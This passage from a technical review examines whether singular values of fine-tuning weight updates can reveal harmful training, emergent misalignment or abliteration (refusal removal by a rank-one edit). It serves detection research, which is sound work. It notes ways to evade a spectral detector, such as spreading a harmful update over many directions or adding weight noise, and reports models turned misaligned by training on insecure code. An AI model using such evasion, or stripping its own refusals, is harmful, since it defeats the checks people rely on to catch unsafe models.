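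The shuffled text produced the most concentrated updates, with 9% of the energy in the top direction on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. This is surprising because shuffled text teaches a model little beyond how often each word occurs. Altaf tested whether the update mainly pushes the model towards frequent words. In the last third of Qwen's layers, the top direction of the shuffled-text update had an average correlation of 0.33 with word frequency, but the instruction and code updates also correlated with it, at 0.25 and 0.19. The cause remains unknown, and Altaf ran this control only once on each model. Still, the result shows that a low stable rank can arise without a small, deliberate change such as teaching a model to refuse.

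The pretrained weights also have a lower stable rank than noise, as does the difference between two unrelated checkpoints, which was 4.4 times lower. A stable rank below that of noise therefore doesn't distinguish the fine-tuning updates by itself. On average, the updates are more concentrated than the pretrained weights, though not in every type of matrix.

None of this training specifically taught refusals, and fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened them in experiments by Cao and colleagues. The comparison is therefore better evidence about learning to follow instructions than about safety training, which could still produce updates with a distinct spectral shape.

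The directions of the updates depend much more on the data. Updates from two instruction-tuning runs with different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.19 on Qwen and 0.42 on SmolLM2, while the similarity between instruction-tuning and Wikipedia updates was below 0.01 on both. The instruction-tuning runs shared 19% of their examples, which may explain part of their agreement. But two Wikipedia runs on Qwen shared only 1% of their examples and still had a similarity of 0.08.

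### Real and half-swapped preferences

Altaf used a stricter control for preference training. The real DPO run used 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by AI models. The control used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half. At the start of training, swapping a pair exactly reverses its effect on the weights, so the preferences cancel on average while the text and the amount of training stay the same.

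On about 190 pairs kept out of training, two real runs with different seeds preferred the better answer 65% and 74% of the time. The control preferred it 51% of the time, which is chance level. Yet the control's update was the same size as the real ones and had almost the same spectrum, with a stable rank of 0.055 against 0.053. This 0.002 difference is slightly larger than the 0.001 between the two real runs, but far smaller than the distance to noise, at 0.436. It would be very hard to tell from a test on singular values which model had learned the preferences.

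The models in the two real runs learned the preferences only weakly, though. Their average DPO losses were 0.69 and 0.70, about the same as the loss of a model identical to its frozen copy (ln 2, or about 0.69). Stronger preference training might produce a clearer spectral signature.

A comparison of signed directions does separate the runs:

| Pair of updates | Cosine | Share of training pairs in common |
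|---|---|---|
| Real run and second real run | 0.084 | 16% |
| Real run and half-swapped run | 0.040 | 100% |
| Second real run and half-swapped run | 0.001 | 16% |

Two random updates to an 896 × 896 matrix would nearly always have a cosine within 0.003 of zero, so a cosine of 0.084 is well above chance. The fairest comparison is between the first and last rows, which have the same share of pairs in common. Even in that comparison, the shared pairs push two real runs the same way, while about half of them push the control the opposite way, which could explain some of the gap without any general preference. Because there was only one half-swapped run, on one model, Altaf does not treat the gap as a measurement of preference learning.

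The sign is needed to distinguish the real runs from the control. The spaces spanned by the top 16 output directions overlap by 0.28 between the two real runs and by 0.27 between a real run and the control. This overlap ignores sign, and reversing a preference mostly reverses the sign of its contribution.

In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar shape in LoRA adapters from 12 preference-training settings, including DPO and reinforcement learning on Qwen and Llama models. They also tested the strong and weak directions separately in two DPO adapters. The top 16 directions alone produced most of the change in behaviour, while the remaining directions alone left the model close to its starting point. When they combined the strong directions of one adapter with the weak directions of the other, the model behaved more like the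 adapter that supplied the strong ones.

Their experiments with corrupted training data suggest that a coherent spectrum forms only when the preferences fit the prompts, which seems to conflict with Altaf's result. The training method may explain the difference, since they trained low-rank adapters and Altaf trained full matrices. Altaf may also have corrupted the data less severely, because every prompt kept its own two answers.

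### Thirteen released pairs

Released models go through much longer training than these small runs, so Altaf also measured thirteen pairs of official checkpoints. Seven compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version, three cover the successive training stages of OLMo 2 1B, and three compare a base model with a specialist in code or maths. In the table, size is the Frobenius norm of the update divided by that of the base weights. The last two columns concern rounding.

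| Update | Size | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise | Directions above noise edge | Directions above rounding floor | Entries exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M instruct | 8.1% | 0.086 | 0.354 | 30 | 96% | 2.5% |
| SmolLM2-360M instruct | 7.6% | 0.039 | 0.356 | 46 | 95% | 2.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B instruct | 6.2% | 0.075 | 0.336 | 140 | 91% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct | 7.8% | 0.280 | 0.434 | 22 | 97% | 2.2% |
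| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 1.2% | 0.051 | 0.432 | 100 | 78% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.7% | 0.124 | 0.342 | 72 | 99% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | 0.082 | 0.373 | 243 | 97% | 2.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT | 9.8% | 0.080 | 0.336 | 137 | – | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 0.4% | 0.012 | 0.336 | 114 | 13% | 38.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B, RL | 0.3% | 0.013 | 0.336 | 99 | 3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 89% | 0.194 | 0.434 | 44 | 100% | 0.2% |
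| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% | 0.191 | 0.432 | 66 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 0.200 | 0.432 | 61 | 100% | 0.1% |

All thirteen updates are more concentrated than noise, and each matrix has on average between 22 and 243 singular values above the noise edge. Altaf sets the edge at the largest singular value of a Gaussian matrix with the same total energy as the update. Because that total includes the strong directions, the edge is slightly too high and the count errs on the low side. By contrast, the rule by Dewage and colleagues set the edge of the full weights too low.

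The outliers are not peculiar to alignment, since the code and maths specialists also have dozens of them. Low stable rank separates the seven instruct releases from the three specialists with an AUROC of 0.86, but the size of the update separates them perfectly, because the specialists trained on far more data. When the base model is the same, the result depends on the model: the instruct version is less concentrated than the code specialist for Qwen2.5-0.5B but more concentrated for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

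### Changes too small to store

The OLMo DPO and RL updates have by far the lowest stable ranks in the table. Both updates are so small that much of what remains of them in the released files may be rounding error, so the low ranks may not mean that preference training produces especially concentrated weight changes.

Developers usually release checkpoints in bf16, a 16-bit number format with 8 significant binary digits. It can represent 1, 1.0078 and 1.0156 but nothing in between, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), bf16 loses changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, while a single step at a learning rate of 0.000003 moves the weight by only about 0.000003. Many such steps can add up to a change large enough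 to register if the training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, but if it stores them only in bf16, rounding erases each step. Altaf's first attempt at the controlled runs stored the weights only in bf16, and 77% to 98% of them never changed. The runs reported above kept the weights in 32-bit precision.

Two released checkpoints also have different rounding errors, which add a small noise matrix to the update computed from their difference. Altaf simulated these errors and took the largest singular value of the resulting matrix as a rounding floor. By Weyl's inequality, rounding alone cannot produce a singular value above this floor. For most of the pairs, at least 91% of the update's singular values are above it, compared with only 13% for OLMo's DPO stage and 3% for its RL stage.

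The simulation probably overstates the problem for such small updates, because it treats the rounding errors in the two checkpoints as independent. When a weight barely moves, both checkpoints often round to the same number, and the stored difference is exactly zero. This happened to 39% of the entries in the DPO update and 52% in the RL update, so rounding did remove detail. Rounding also adds many tiny singular values, which inflate a count of directions but hardly affect stable rank. A few strong directions survive in the OLMo updates, but Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from them.

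The same effect explains much of an earlier report by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 92% of weights kept the same stored bf16 value after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. When they raised the learning rate, most of the unchanged weights began to change. They argue that precision is only part of the explanation, because the visible changes fall in similar places across runs with different data and algorithms.

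A hub with the right reference model could count unchanged weights with very little compute, since this requires no singular values. In the 15 models that Zhu and colleagues examined, the count perfectly separates reinforcement learning from SFT. But a high count mainly indicates that the update was small. OLMo's DPO stage, which left 39% of weights unchanged, would be grouped with the reinforcement learning models, and so might a small fine-tuning update that weakened refusals.

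These counts also cast doubt on a result by Qi, Tang and Zhu. They compared an SFT model and a reinforcement learning model trained on matched data and found nearly identical updates, with a cosine of 0.98 and a size of about 8% of the weights. They concluded that the choice of algorithm has almost no effect on the direction of an update. But they computed the updates by subtracting the weights of Qwen3-14B, which had already been post-trained. Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base as the parent of both models and found that 68% of the reinforcement learning model's weights were identical to it, which is hard to reconcile with a change of 8%. Both updates probably consist mostly of the difference between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-14B-Base, which would make them look alike whatever the later training did.

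### Does an unchanged effective rank make alignment superficial?

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use. In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this in the weights by calculating the effective rank of full weight matrices in seven pairs of base and instruct models, with up to 30 billion parameters. They found almost no difference within each pair. One attention matrix in Qwen3-14B, for example, had an effective rank of 935 both before and after post-training. They inferred that post-training largely preserves the directions learned in pretraining and is therefore superficial.

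The measurement is sound, and Altaf reproduced it on two of the pairs. Post-training changed the effective rank by 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.06% in Qwen3-8B. But the inference about directions does not follow, because effective rank does not depend on the singular vectors, and He and Cao found that post-training rotates them.

Altaf's main reply is a control with random updates. The real update to Qwen3-0.6B is 12.7% of the size of the weights. A random update of that size adds only about 0.127², or 1.6%, to the weights' energy and spreads it over all directions, so the effective rank should barely change, and it changed by 0.5%. But as described earlier, such updates cut accuracy on GSM8K from 59.5% to about 5%. Some of the damaged models rambled until they reached the length limit, but even their completed answers were right only 7% to 8% of the time, compared with 63% for the intact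 base model. Adding random noise of the same size to the instruct model cut its accuracy from 64.5% to 11.9%.

Effective rank can therefore stay nearly constant whether the model still works as an assistant or has been ruined. Across Altaf's seven instruct pairs, a random update did change effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real one, so post-training does not affect the spectrum randomly. The hypothesis may still be right, but a stable effective rank does not imply a superficial change in behaviour. The damage test covers only one model and one task, but a single counterexample is enough to show this.

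Qi, Tang and Zhu provide a larger example without artificial noise. SFT raised MiMo-7B's average on five maths benchmarks from 9.6% to 65.6%. The stable rank of its weight matrices rose by only about 3%, and the cosine similarity between the lists of singular values before and after SFT was above 0.9999. The spectrum cannot show whether the base model already had the ability to solve those problems.

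Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to edit models. Their method, Timber, calculates the effective rank of the update, keeps that many of its strongest directions, and shrinks or removes the rest. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Timber raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 23.7% to 28.8%, a gain equivalent to ten questions. The average score over five benchmarks rose by at most 1.7 points for any of the seven models.

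The cutoff is very high because effective rank gives heavy weight to the tail. In Qwen3-0.6B, it leaves 98.9% of the update's energy unchanged. Altaf tested the recommended edit on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and found no measurable effect (95% interval ±0.8 points). On GPQA-Diamond, the gain was 0.9 points (interval −2.1 to +4.0). That excludes a five-point gain under Altaf's settings, but not a small one. Altaf's prompts and answer limits also differed from those of Wu and colleagues.

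Shrinking the whole update by about a quarter raised GSM8K accuracy more, by 3.4 points. Shrinking it by roughly a third lowered GPQA-Diamond accuracy by about 3 points, though the interval included zero.

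## When a random matrix test can detect a harmful update

Random matrix theory specifies exactly how few directions a harmful change must be concentrated in to stand out from the rest of an update. A model hub could use this to detect harmful updates only if harmless training spread its changes more evenly, and the available measurements suggest it does not.

Gupta (2026), in *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment*, sets out the argument for such a test. It has three premises:

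1. An update consists of diffuse random noise plus a few planted directions, which carry what the model learned.
2. A planted direction produces a singular value above the noise edge only if its strength exceeds a threshold.
3. Harmful training puts its strength into a few directions, while harmless training of the same size spreads it over many.

If all three conditions hold, an analyst can detect harmful training from the singular values of an update, without examples of bad behaviour. The threshold is a theorem, but Gupta reports no measurement of the contrast between harmful and harmless training, which is still a hypothesis.

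### The threshold for one direction

Let the matrix have p rows and q columns, with q no larger than p, and let γ = q/p. (This is the ratio called λ in the Marchenko–Pastur formula above.) With one planted direction, the update is

ΔW = N + β·a·bᵀ.

N is noise with independent entries of standard deviation σ. The planted part multiplies the input's component along the unit vector b by β and outputs the result along the unit vector a. Its strength is θ = β²/(pσ²).

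Suppose that ΔW has a singular value s above the noise edge, with input direction v and output direction u. Then ΔW·v = s·u and ΔWᵀ·u = s·v. Solving these two equations for the components of u and v along the planted vectors gives, in a large matrix,

a·u = β·g(s)·(b·v) and b·v = β·h(s)·(a·u).

Here h(s) is the average of s/(s² − sᵢ²) over the q singular values sᵢ of the noise, and g(s) is the same average with p − q zeros added to the list. The other terms vanish because a and b have nothing to do with the noise. Substituting one equation into the other leaves

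β²·g(s)·h(s) = 1.

Above the noise edge, g(s)·h(s) falls as s grows, from a maximum of 1/(σ²√(pq)) at the edge. The equation therefore has a solution, and the direction produces an outlier, only if β² > σ²√(pq), or equivalently θ > √γ.

*Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché) proved that such a transition occurs for complex Gaussian data. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) extended the result to the singular values of rectangular matrices with many kinds of noise. It also showed that the threshold depends on how the density of the noise singular values falls off near the edge of their range. If the noise were a random rotation, whose singular values all equal 1, even the weakest planted direction would produce an outlier.

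For independent noise, the largest squared singular value divided by p (Gupta's "eigenvalue") ends up at

σ²(1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ) = σ²(1 + γ + θ + γ/θ)

when θ is above the threshold. The sum θ + γ/θ is smallest at θ = √γ, where the whole expression equals σ²(1 + √γ)², the noise edge. The outlier therefore emerges smoothly from the edge as the strength grows.

### Sharing the strength among several directions

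With several planted directions, each has to pass the threshold by itself. If r directions share a total strength τ equally, each has strength τ/r, so they are visible only if τ/r > √γ, or

r < τ/√γ.

Gupta calls τ/√γ the critical rank. The table covers a square matrix, where γ = 1 and the noise edge is at 4σ², with a total strength of 4. The last column gives the share of the top singular vector's squared length that lies in the planted directions.

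| Directions sharing the strength | Strength of each | Largest eigenvalue | Share in planted directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.25σ² | 75% |
| 2 | 2 | 4.5σ² | 50% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4.08σ² | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 4σ² | 0% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4σ² | 0% |

All five updates have the same planted energy, but the test can't detect the last two. A detectable outlier also gives an estimate of the planted direction. Gupta proposes adding that direction to the model's activity, or subtracting it, to check whether this changes the harmful behaviour.

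The critical rank also depends on the shape of the matrix. For an 11008 × 4096 feed-forward matrix, γ is 0.37 and the critical rank at the same total strength is 6.6, so six directions could share the strength equally and still be visible. If the strength is shared unequally, a single direction above the threshold still produces an outlier, no matter how many weak ones there are.

A total strength of 4 is very small, only 0.1% of the noise's energy in a 4096 × 4096 matrix. If the planted part had 10% of the noise's energy, the critical rank would be about 410, though the formula is only a guide at that rank because the theorem assumes a small, fixed number of directions. A harmless update that strong would go undetected only if its learned part were spread almost evenly over hundreds of directions.

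The same formula suggests two ways to evade the test. Gupta notes that an attacker could spread a harmful update over more directions. Adding random noise to the weights would also work, because θ is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise. Doubling σ would reduce a strength of 4 to 1 and hide the update. The damage to the model would depend on the size of the update, because a larger update takes more noise to hide. In Altaf's experiment, noise at 12.7% of the size of the weights ruined Qwen3-0.6B.

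### Calibrating the test

The Tracy–Widom law describes how much the largest singular value of a large Gaussian matrix varies around the noise edge, so an analyst can use it to decide how far above the edge to set the cutoff. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the largest noise eigenvalue has a typical spread of about 0.01σ² and exceeds 4.009σ² only 5% of the time. The three-direction update in the table, at 4.08σ², would be easy to detect.

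Gupta overstates how well the test can detect directions just above the threshold. The paper gives the smallest detectable excess over the threshold as order p^(−2/3), which is 0.004 for this matrix. But the formula for the outlier puts it σ²(θ − √γ)²/θ above the edge, and this distance grows with the square of the excess. The smallest detectable excess is therefore of order p^(−1/3), and a planted direction needs a strength of about 1.1, not 1.004, to reach the 5% cutoff. The difference is unimportant for strong directions.

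Real updates are not Gaussian, so Gupta recommends a permutation test as the main calibration. The analyst shuffles the entries of ΔW, as in Prakash and Martin's test for overfitting, or flips their signs at random, then recomputes the largest eigenvalue. If the original eigenvalue is larger than those from all 999 shuffles, the p-value is 0.001. Testing a whole model requires a stricter cutoff than testing a single matrix, because a 5% test on the 224 main matrices of Llama-2-7B would flag about 11 of them even if every update were noise.

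Both calibrations control the false alarm rate on noise, not on harmless fine-tunes. Any fine-tune that leaves a pattern in the weights can fail the test. Altaf found outliers in all thirteen released updates, including the code and maths specialists, so a hub that used this test to look for harm would flag nearly every update.

Gupta's answer is to compare a suspect model with a harmless control whose update has the same energy, so that the test does not simply detect longer training. The size of an update can mislead a detector. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a weight test that wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the updates to a common size removed both false alarms.

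Rescaling would not help Gupta's test in the same way. Multiplying an update by a constant multiplies its largest eigenvalue and σ² by the same factor, so the ratio between them, which the test uses, stays the same. A longer run can also change the shape of an update, as it did in Altaf's code runs. The control must therefore come from a matched training run. Even then, two updates with the same total energy may have different τ because they may contain different amounts of noise.

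### The threshold in real weight matrices

The theory works fairly well outside its idealised setting. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) applied the theorem by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi to LoRA adapters, with the pretrained matrix W in place of the noise, to predict when an adapter creates an "intruder", a leading singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix that is nearly at right angles to all the original ones. They used the measured singular values of W to calculate how strong an adapter had to be in each layer to create one, then scaled 18 trained adapters up and down to find the strength at which intruders appeared.

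The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of 9,840 tests on individual matrices. Guessing each adapter's median threshold for all its layers would have done equally well (83%), so the theory's ability to rank layers is better evidence for it. Predicted and measured thresholds had an average correlation of 0.66. The theory also separated layers with intruders from layers without them at an average AUROC of 0.89.

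To test the role of concentration, Xie and Alanwar added artificial updates of equal size to about 24 matrices from a Qwen model, either in one random direction or spread over 16. The single-direction update created intruders at the predicted strength in every matrix. The spread-out update had to be about three times as strong to create them, while a simple calculation predicts four times. Concentration alone was not sufficient, because a single direction aligned with the strongest pretrained directions created no intruders at any strength.

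The adapters were trained on maths problems or general instructions, and none was meant to be harmful, yet the number of intruders varied widely between base models. With rank-256 adapters at their normal strength, 91% of the matrices in Mistral-7B had an intruder, compared with 8–17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and none in OLMo-2-7B. Halving the learning rate reduced Mistral's share to 27%. Whether a fine-tuned matrix has an outlier can therefore depend on the base model and the training settings alone.

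### Are harmful updates concentrated?

The evidence for concentration comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this by training models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful answers to ordinary questions.

Gupta relies on three papers from 2025. Turner and colleagues induced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter. Soligo and colleagues found that one direction in a model's internal activity accounts for most of the misbehaviour. Arturi and colleagues found that the weight updates from different harmful tasks share a low-dimensional subspace.

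The rank-one result shows that a concentrated update is enough to cause harm. Because the researchers fixed the rank in advance, it does not show that harmful training tends to produce such updates. A harmless rank-one adapter would be just as concentrated. Adapters also lack the diffuse noise from which an outlier could emerge, and Gupta accepts that the test has to be evaluated on full fine-tunes.

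A larger study gives some support to a link between low rank and broad misbehaviour. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. With full fine-tuning on the same data, it was 0.3%. They suggest that a low-rank adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it draws on a misaligned persona that the model already has.

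But this was a single series of runs, and every rank-64 adapter also fitted the training data better than every rank-1 adapter. Drake and Eberstadt therefore attribute the trend to how far training went rather than to rank alone. In the 7B and 14B versions of the model, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

The same study also shows that training can cause misalignment without a low-rank constraint. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32B model's answers misaligned, compared with 1% after training on good medical advice. So the low rate after insecure code was not a general property of full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt did not report the singular values of these updates, so the harmful update may still have been concentrated in a few of them.

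A model's activations are a poor guide to the spectrum of its weights. Gupta reports that Soligo and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.04 between the direction written by the adapter and the activation direction that drove the misbehaviour. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that one direction separated aligned from misaligned activations with 99.6% accuracy in four model families, and that training a control model on secure code produced no such direction. This is a strong result about activations, but many different weight updates, concentrated or diffuse, could produce the same direction.

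The premise is safest where an edit has low rank by construction, as with the nearly rank-one edits that remove refusals.

### Are harmless updates diffuse?

Gupta says the whole approach depends on measuring the rank of harmless updates. Altaf has since measured it for small models, and the results are unfavourable. In the square query matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the update from training on Wikipedia had a stable rank of about 3.1% of the maximum. Its largest eigenvalue was about 32σ², or eight times the noise edge, where σ² is the mean squared entry of the update. The concentrated update in Gupta's example reaches only 6.25σ².

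A plausible reason is that each token's gradient for a weight matrix is an error signal multiplied by the layer's input, and a few directions dominate those inputs whatever the text. Adding up many of these gradients should produce a few dominant directions in the update too. Altaf mentions a similar mechanism but did not test it. If this explanation is right, the noise assumption in premise 1 is also wrong, because the entries of an update would not be independent even apart from what the model learned.

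The harmless update that Xie and Alanwar studied was also concentrated relative to noise, which is the comparison Gupta's test makes. When they fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless data, the update spread over about 345 directions, as measured by the participation ratio, whereas pure noise in matrices of the same shapes would average about 2,200. Their result appears to show the opposite because the update was diffuse compared with a LoRA adapter and weak compared with the pretrained weights. Its strongest new direction had less than 1% of the strength needed to create an intruder.

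Other researchers assume that ordinary updates have outliers. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), which aims to restore abilities that fine-tuning has damaged, also models an update as spikes above a Marchenko–Pastur bulk. It treats the spikes as whatever structure the fine-tuning added and does not suggest that they indicate harm.

Harmless training can also produce shared subspaces. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of updates trained on different harmless data. On Qwen2.5-0.5B they overlapped by 0.20 to 0.22, where 1 means identical subspaces and chance gives about 0.04. Runs on the same kind of data with different seeds overlapped only slightly more, at 0.26 to 0.32. This small gap is a problem for Gupta's fallback test, which compares the leading subspaces of a suspect model and its control. The gap was much wider on SmolLM2-360M, where the overlap was 0.12 to 0.13 for different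 data and 0.34 to 0.51 for the same kind of data, so the fallback may work on some models.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that a first training step on harmless chat shifted a model further towards misaligned answers than a first step on insecure code. The step on insecure code, in turn, shifted it further than a step on the same code presented as educational.

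These results do not refute the hypothesis that harmful updates are more concentrated than harmless ones, because Altaf trained no harmful models. A harmful update could still have a larger outlier than a matched control. But both outliers would be far above the threshold √γ, so the test would have to measure the difference between the two updates instead of checking which one exceeds the threshold.

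No study appears to have made this comparison for full fine-tunes of equal size since Gupta proposed it. The models that Drake and Eberstadt trained on bad and good medical advice would be a natural place to start, because they share a base model and training recipe but behave very differently. A study would need several seeds of each to tell whether any difference in their singular values came from the harmful content or from ordinary variation between runs.

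## Models with refusals removed by a weight edit

Abliteration should be the easiest loss of safety to detect from singular values, because it makes a rank-one update to every matrix it changes. On public checkpoints, a score based on this pattern separates uncensored models from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.90. But removing a direction unrelated to refusal produces the same pattern, and an edit that strengthens refusals can too. A high score therefore shows what kind of edit someone made, but not whether the model became less safe.

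Uncensored models are common. Sokhansanj counted 8,608 Hugging Face repositories that hold models with altered safety behaviour, as cited in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026). Such models complied with 74% to 80% of unsafe requests, while the originals complied with 19%.

### Why the update has rank one

Let u be a direction in a matrix's output space, written as a vector of length 1. For an input x, the output is Wx, and its component along u is uᵀWx. Subtracting that component from every output gives the edited matrix

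W′ = W − u(uᵀW), so ΔW = −u(uᵀW).

Here uᵀW is a single row of numbers, so ΔW is a column multiplied by a row, and its output always lies along u. It therefore has only one nonzero singular value, equal to the length of uᵀW, and its top-direction energy share is 1. That share is about 0.001 in a 4096 × 4096 noise matrix, and it averaged 0.04 to 0.10 in Altaf's fine-tunes on instructions, Wikipedia and code.

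The matrix A from the earlier example has rows (6, 8) and (4, −3). If u = (0.6, 0.8), then uᵀA = (6.8, 2.4), and the update has rows (−4.08, −1.44) and (−5.44, −1.92). The second row is 4/3 of the first, so the update has rank one, and its only nonzero singular value is √(6.8² + 2.4²) ≈ 7.2. The edited matrix has rows (1.92, 6.56) and (−1.44, −4.92), and its outputs have no component along u.

This derivation does not depend on what u represents, so a direction chosen at random would also give an energy share of 1. Strengthening the component along u instead of removing it would give the same share, whatever the size of the change.

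Rounding hardly weakens the mark in a full-precision release. If u is a typical one of 4,096 output directions, it holds about 1/4096 of the matrix's energy, so the update is about 1/64, or 1.6%, of the size of the weights. Bf16 rounding errors are about 0.15% of that size and add roughly 1% to the update's energy, so the share falls only to about 0.99.

Many uploads are compressed, storing each weight in about 4 bits with errors of roughly a tenth of a typical weight. Those errors would hold about 40 times as much energy as the edit, reducing the edit's share of the total to about 2%. Comparing the edit's singular value with the noise edge would work better. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 1, the edit's singular value would be about 64, while the noise edge of the errors would be about 13.

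The spectrum of the full matrix hardly changes. Each singular value after the edit lies between the original value in the same position and the next smaller original value, so almost none of the 4,096 values can move far. Only the smallest drops to zero. In the small example, the singular values 10 and 5 become 8.5 and 0.

In principle, that zero could reveal the edit without a reference model. It would be easiest to see in a wide matrix, such as the 4096 × 14336 matrix at the end of each feed-forward block in Llama-3.1-8B. If the entries have a standard deviation of 1, bf16 rounding would raise the zero to only about 0.2, far below the lower noise edge of about 56. But Staats and colleagues found unusually small singular values in matrices of this kind without any such edit, so a hub would first have to measure how small these values normally get in each model family.

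### Two signals on public checkpoints

Hurtado's *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* tests the rank-one mark using the registry of 273 public checkpoints mentioned earlier, which covers the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and DeepSeek's R1 distillations of Qwen. The detection figures come from only 94 of these checkpoints, because Hurtado ran everything on one Apple computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. Of the 94, 57 are uncensored and 37 are harmless edits of models from the same families: 26 instruction fine-tunes, 9 merges (which combine the weights of several models) and 2 official instruction-tuned releases.

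The audit combines two signals, and only one of them can be computed without running the candidate model.

**Weight energy** is the share of ΔW's energy that lies in its top direction. Hurtado calculates it for the matrices that write the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks to the residual stream, then averages it over roughly the middle third of the layers. This requires the weights of the candidate and of a genuine reference model, but doesn't require running either one.

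**The activation gap** requires running the model on harmful and harmless requests. It is the distance between the model's internal activations for the two kinds of request, along a refusal direction taken from the reference model, divided by the same distance in the reference. A value near 1 means the model still separates the requests about as much as the reference does, and a value near 0 means the separation is gone.

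The combined score is the sum of the two signals on a common scale. The table gives results first with the threshold set on the same models being tested, then with the threshold set on every model family except the one being tested.

| Score | AUROC | Detected, same models | False positives, same models | Detected, held-out families | False positives, held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
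| Activation gap | 0.84 | 63% | 14% | – | – |
| Weight energy | 0.90 | 90% | 22% | 72% | 11% |
| Combined | 0.95 | – | 14% | 90% | 11% |

Weight energy is the better of the two signals by AUROC, and it catches some uncensored models that the activation gap misses, including models edited with newer recipes and some reasoning models. Its weakness is false positives, since at a threshold of 0.5 it flags about 8 of the 37 harmless models. When false positives are held to 11% on unfamiliar model families, it misses 28% of the uncensored models, compared with 10% for the combined score.

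The 57 uncensored models are not all pure rank-one edits. If they were, each would have an energy share of 1, and missing more than a quarter of them would be surprising. Hurtado calls them abliterations in the summary, but the selection rule also included models fine-tuned to be uncensored, and training does not guarantee a low-rank update. Some edits also remove several directions, so the update has one nonzero singular value for each direction removed, and the top direction holds only part of the energy.

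The subtraction is essential to the method. Hurtado took the energy measure from *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), which uses the strongest directions of an update to detect backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their backdoor detector on the full weights of five models for which it had a perfect detection rate when applied to the updates. It was still perfect on two of them, but on one it did no better than chance. They suspect that noise left over from the models' random initialisation interferes with detection.

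### Edits that leave the same mark

Hurtado's own controls show that a high energy share reveals little about refusal, because weight energy cannot distinguish two edited models that respond very differently to harmful requests. One edit removed a direction at right angles to the refusal direction. The weight energy was 1.0, as the algebra predicts, but the activation gap stayed at 0.99 and the model kept refusing. A guard model (a language model trained to judge safety) rated none of the edited model's answers to harmful requests as unsafe. When the edit removed the refusal direction itself, the guard rated 75% of the answers as unsafe and the activation gap fell to about zero.

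Hurtado also tested safety hardening, which trains a model to refuse more robustly, on an abliterated model that refused only 12% of requests. After hardening, the model refused all of them, but its weight energy was still 1.0, the highest possible score. This result is harder to interpret than the first because, if Hurtado subtracted the original aligned model, the update included the earlier abliteration, which could account for the high score by itself.

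Hurtado tried to reduce the false alarms by checking whether the update's strongest output direction lines up with the refusal direction, but this did not help. Hardening also acts along the refusal direction, so a comparison that ignores sign does not distinguish it from removal.

Another variant takes the sign into account by measuring how much of the reference weights' output along the refusal direction is missing from the candidate. It gives 0 if the direction is intact or strengthened and 1 if it is completely removed. The refusal direction comes from the reference model, so the test still doesn't require running the candidate. Hurtado calculated this score for several refusal directions and took the largest. On held-out families, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless models correctly passed. The figures in the table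 give about 0.80 for weight energy alone and 0.89 for the combined score. Adding the direction to a weight test therefore gained little on these models, but the evaluation included no hardened models, where the sign should matter most.

A harmless low-rank adapter can also score close to 1 once merged, while full fine-tunes like Altaf's would fall far below the 0.5 threshold. The false positive rate on a hub would therefore depend heavily on how many of its harmless uploads came from adapters and on those adapters' ranks.

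Hurtado accepts that weight energy alone is not sufficient evidence that refusals were removed. The combined score also includes the activation gap, which links the score to refusal but requires running the model.

### The sample and its labels

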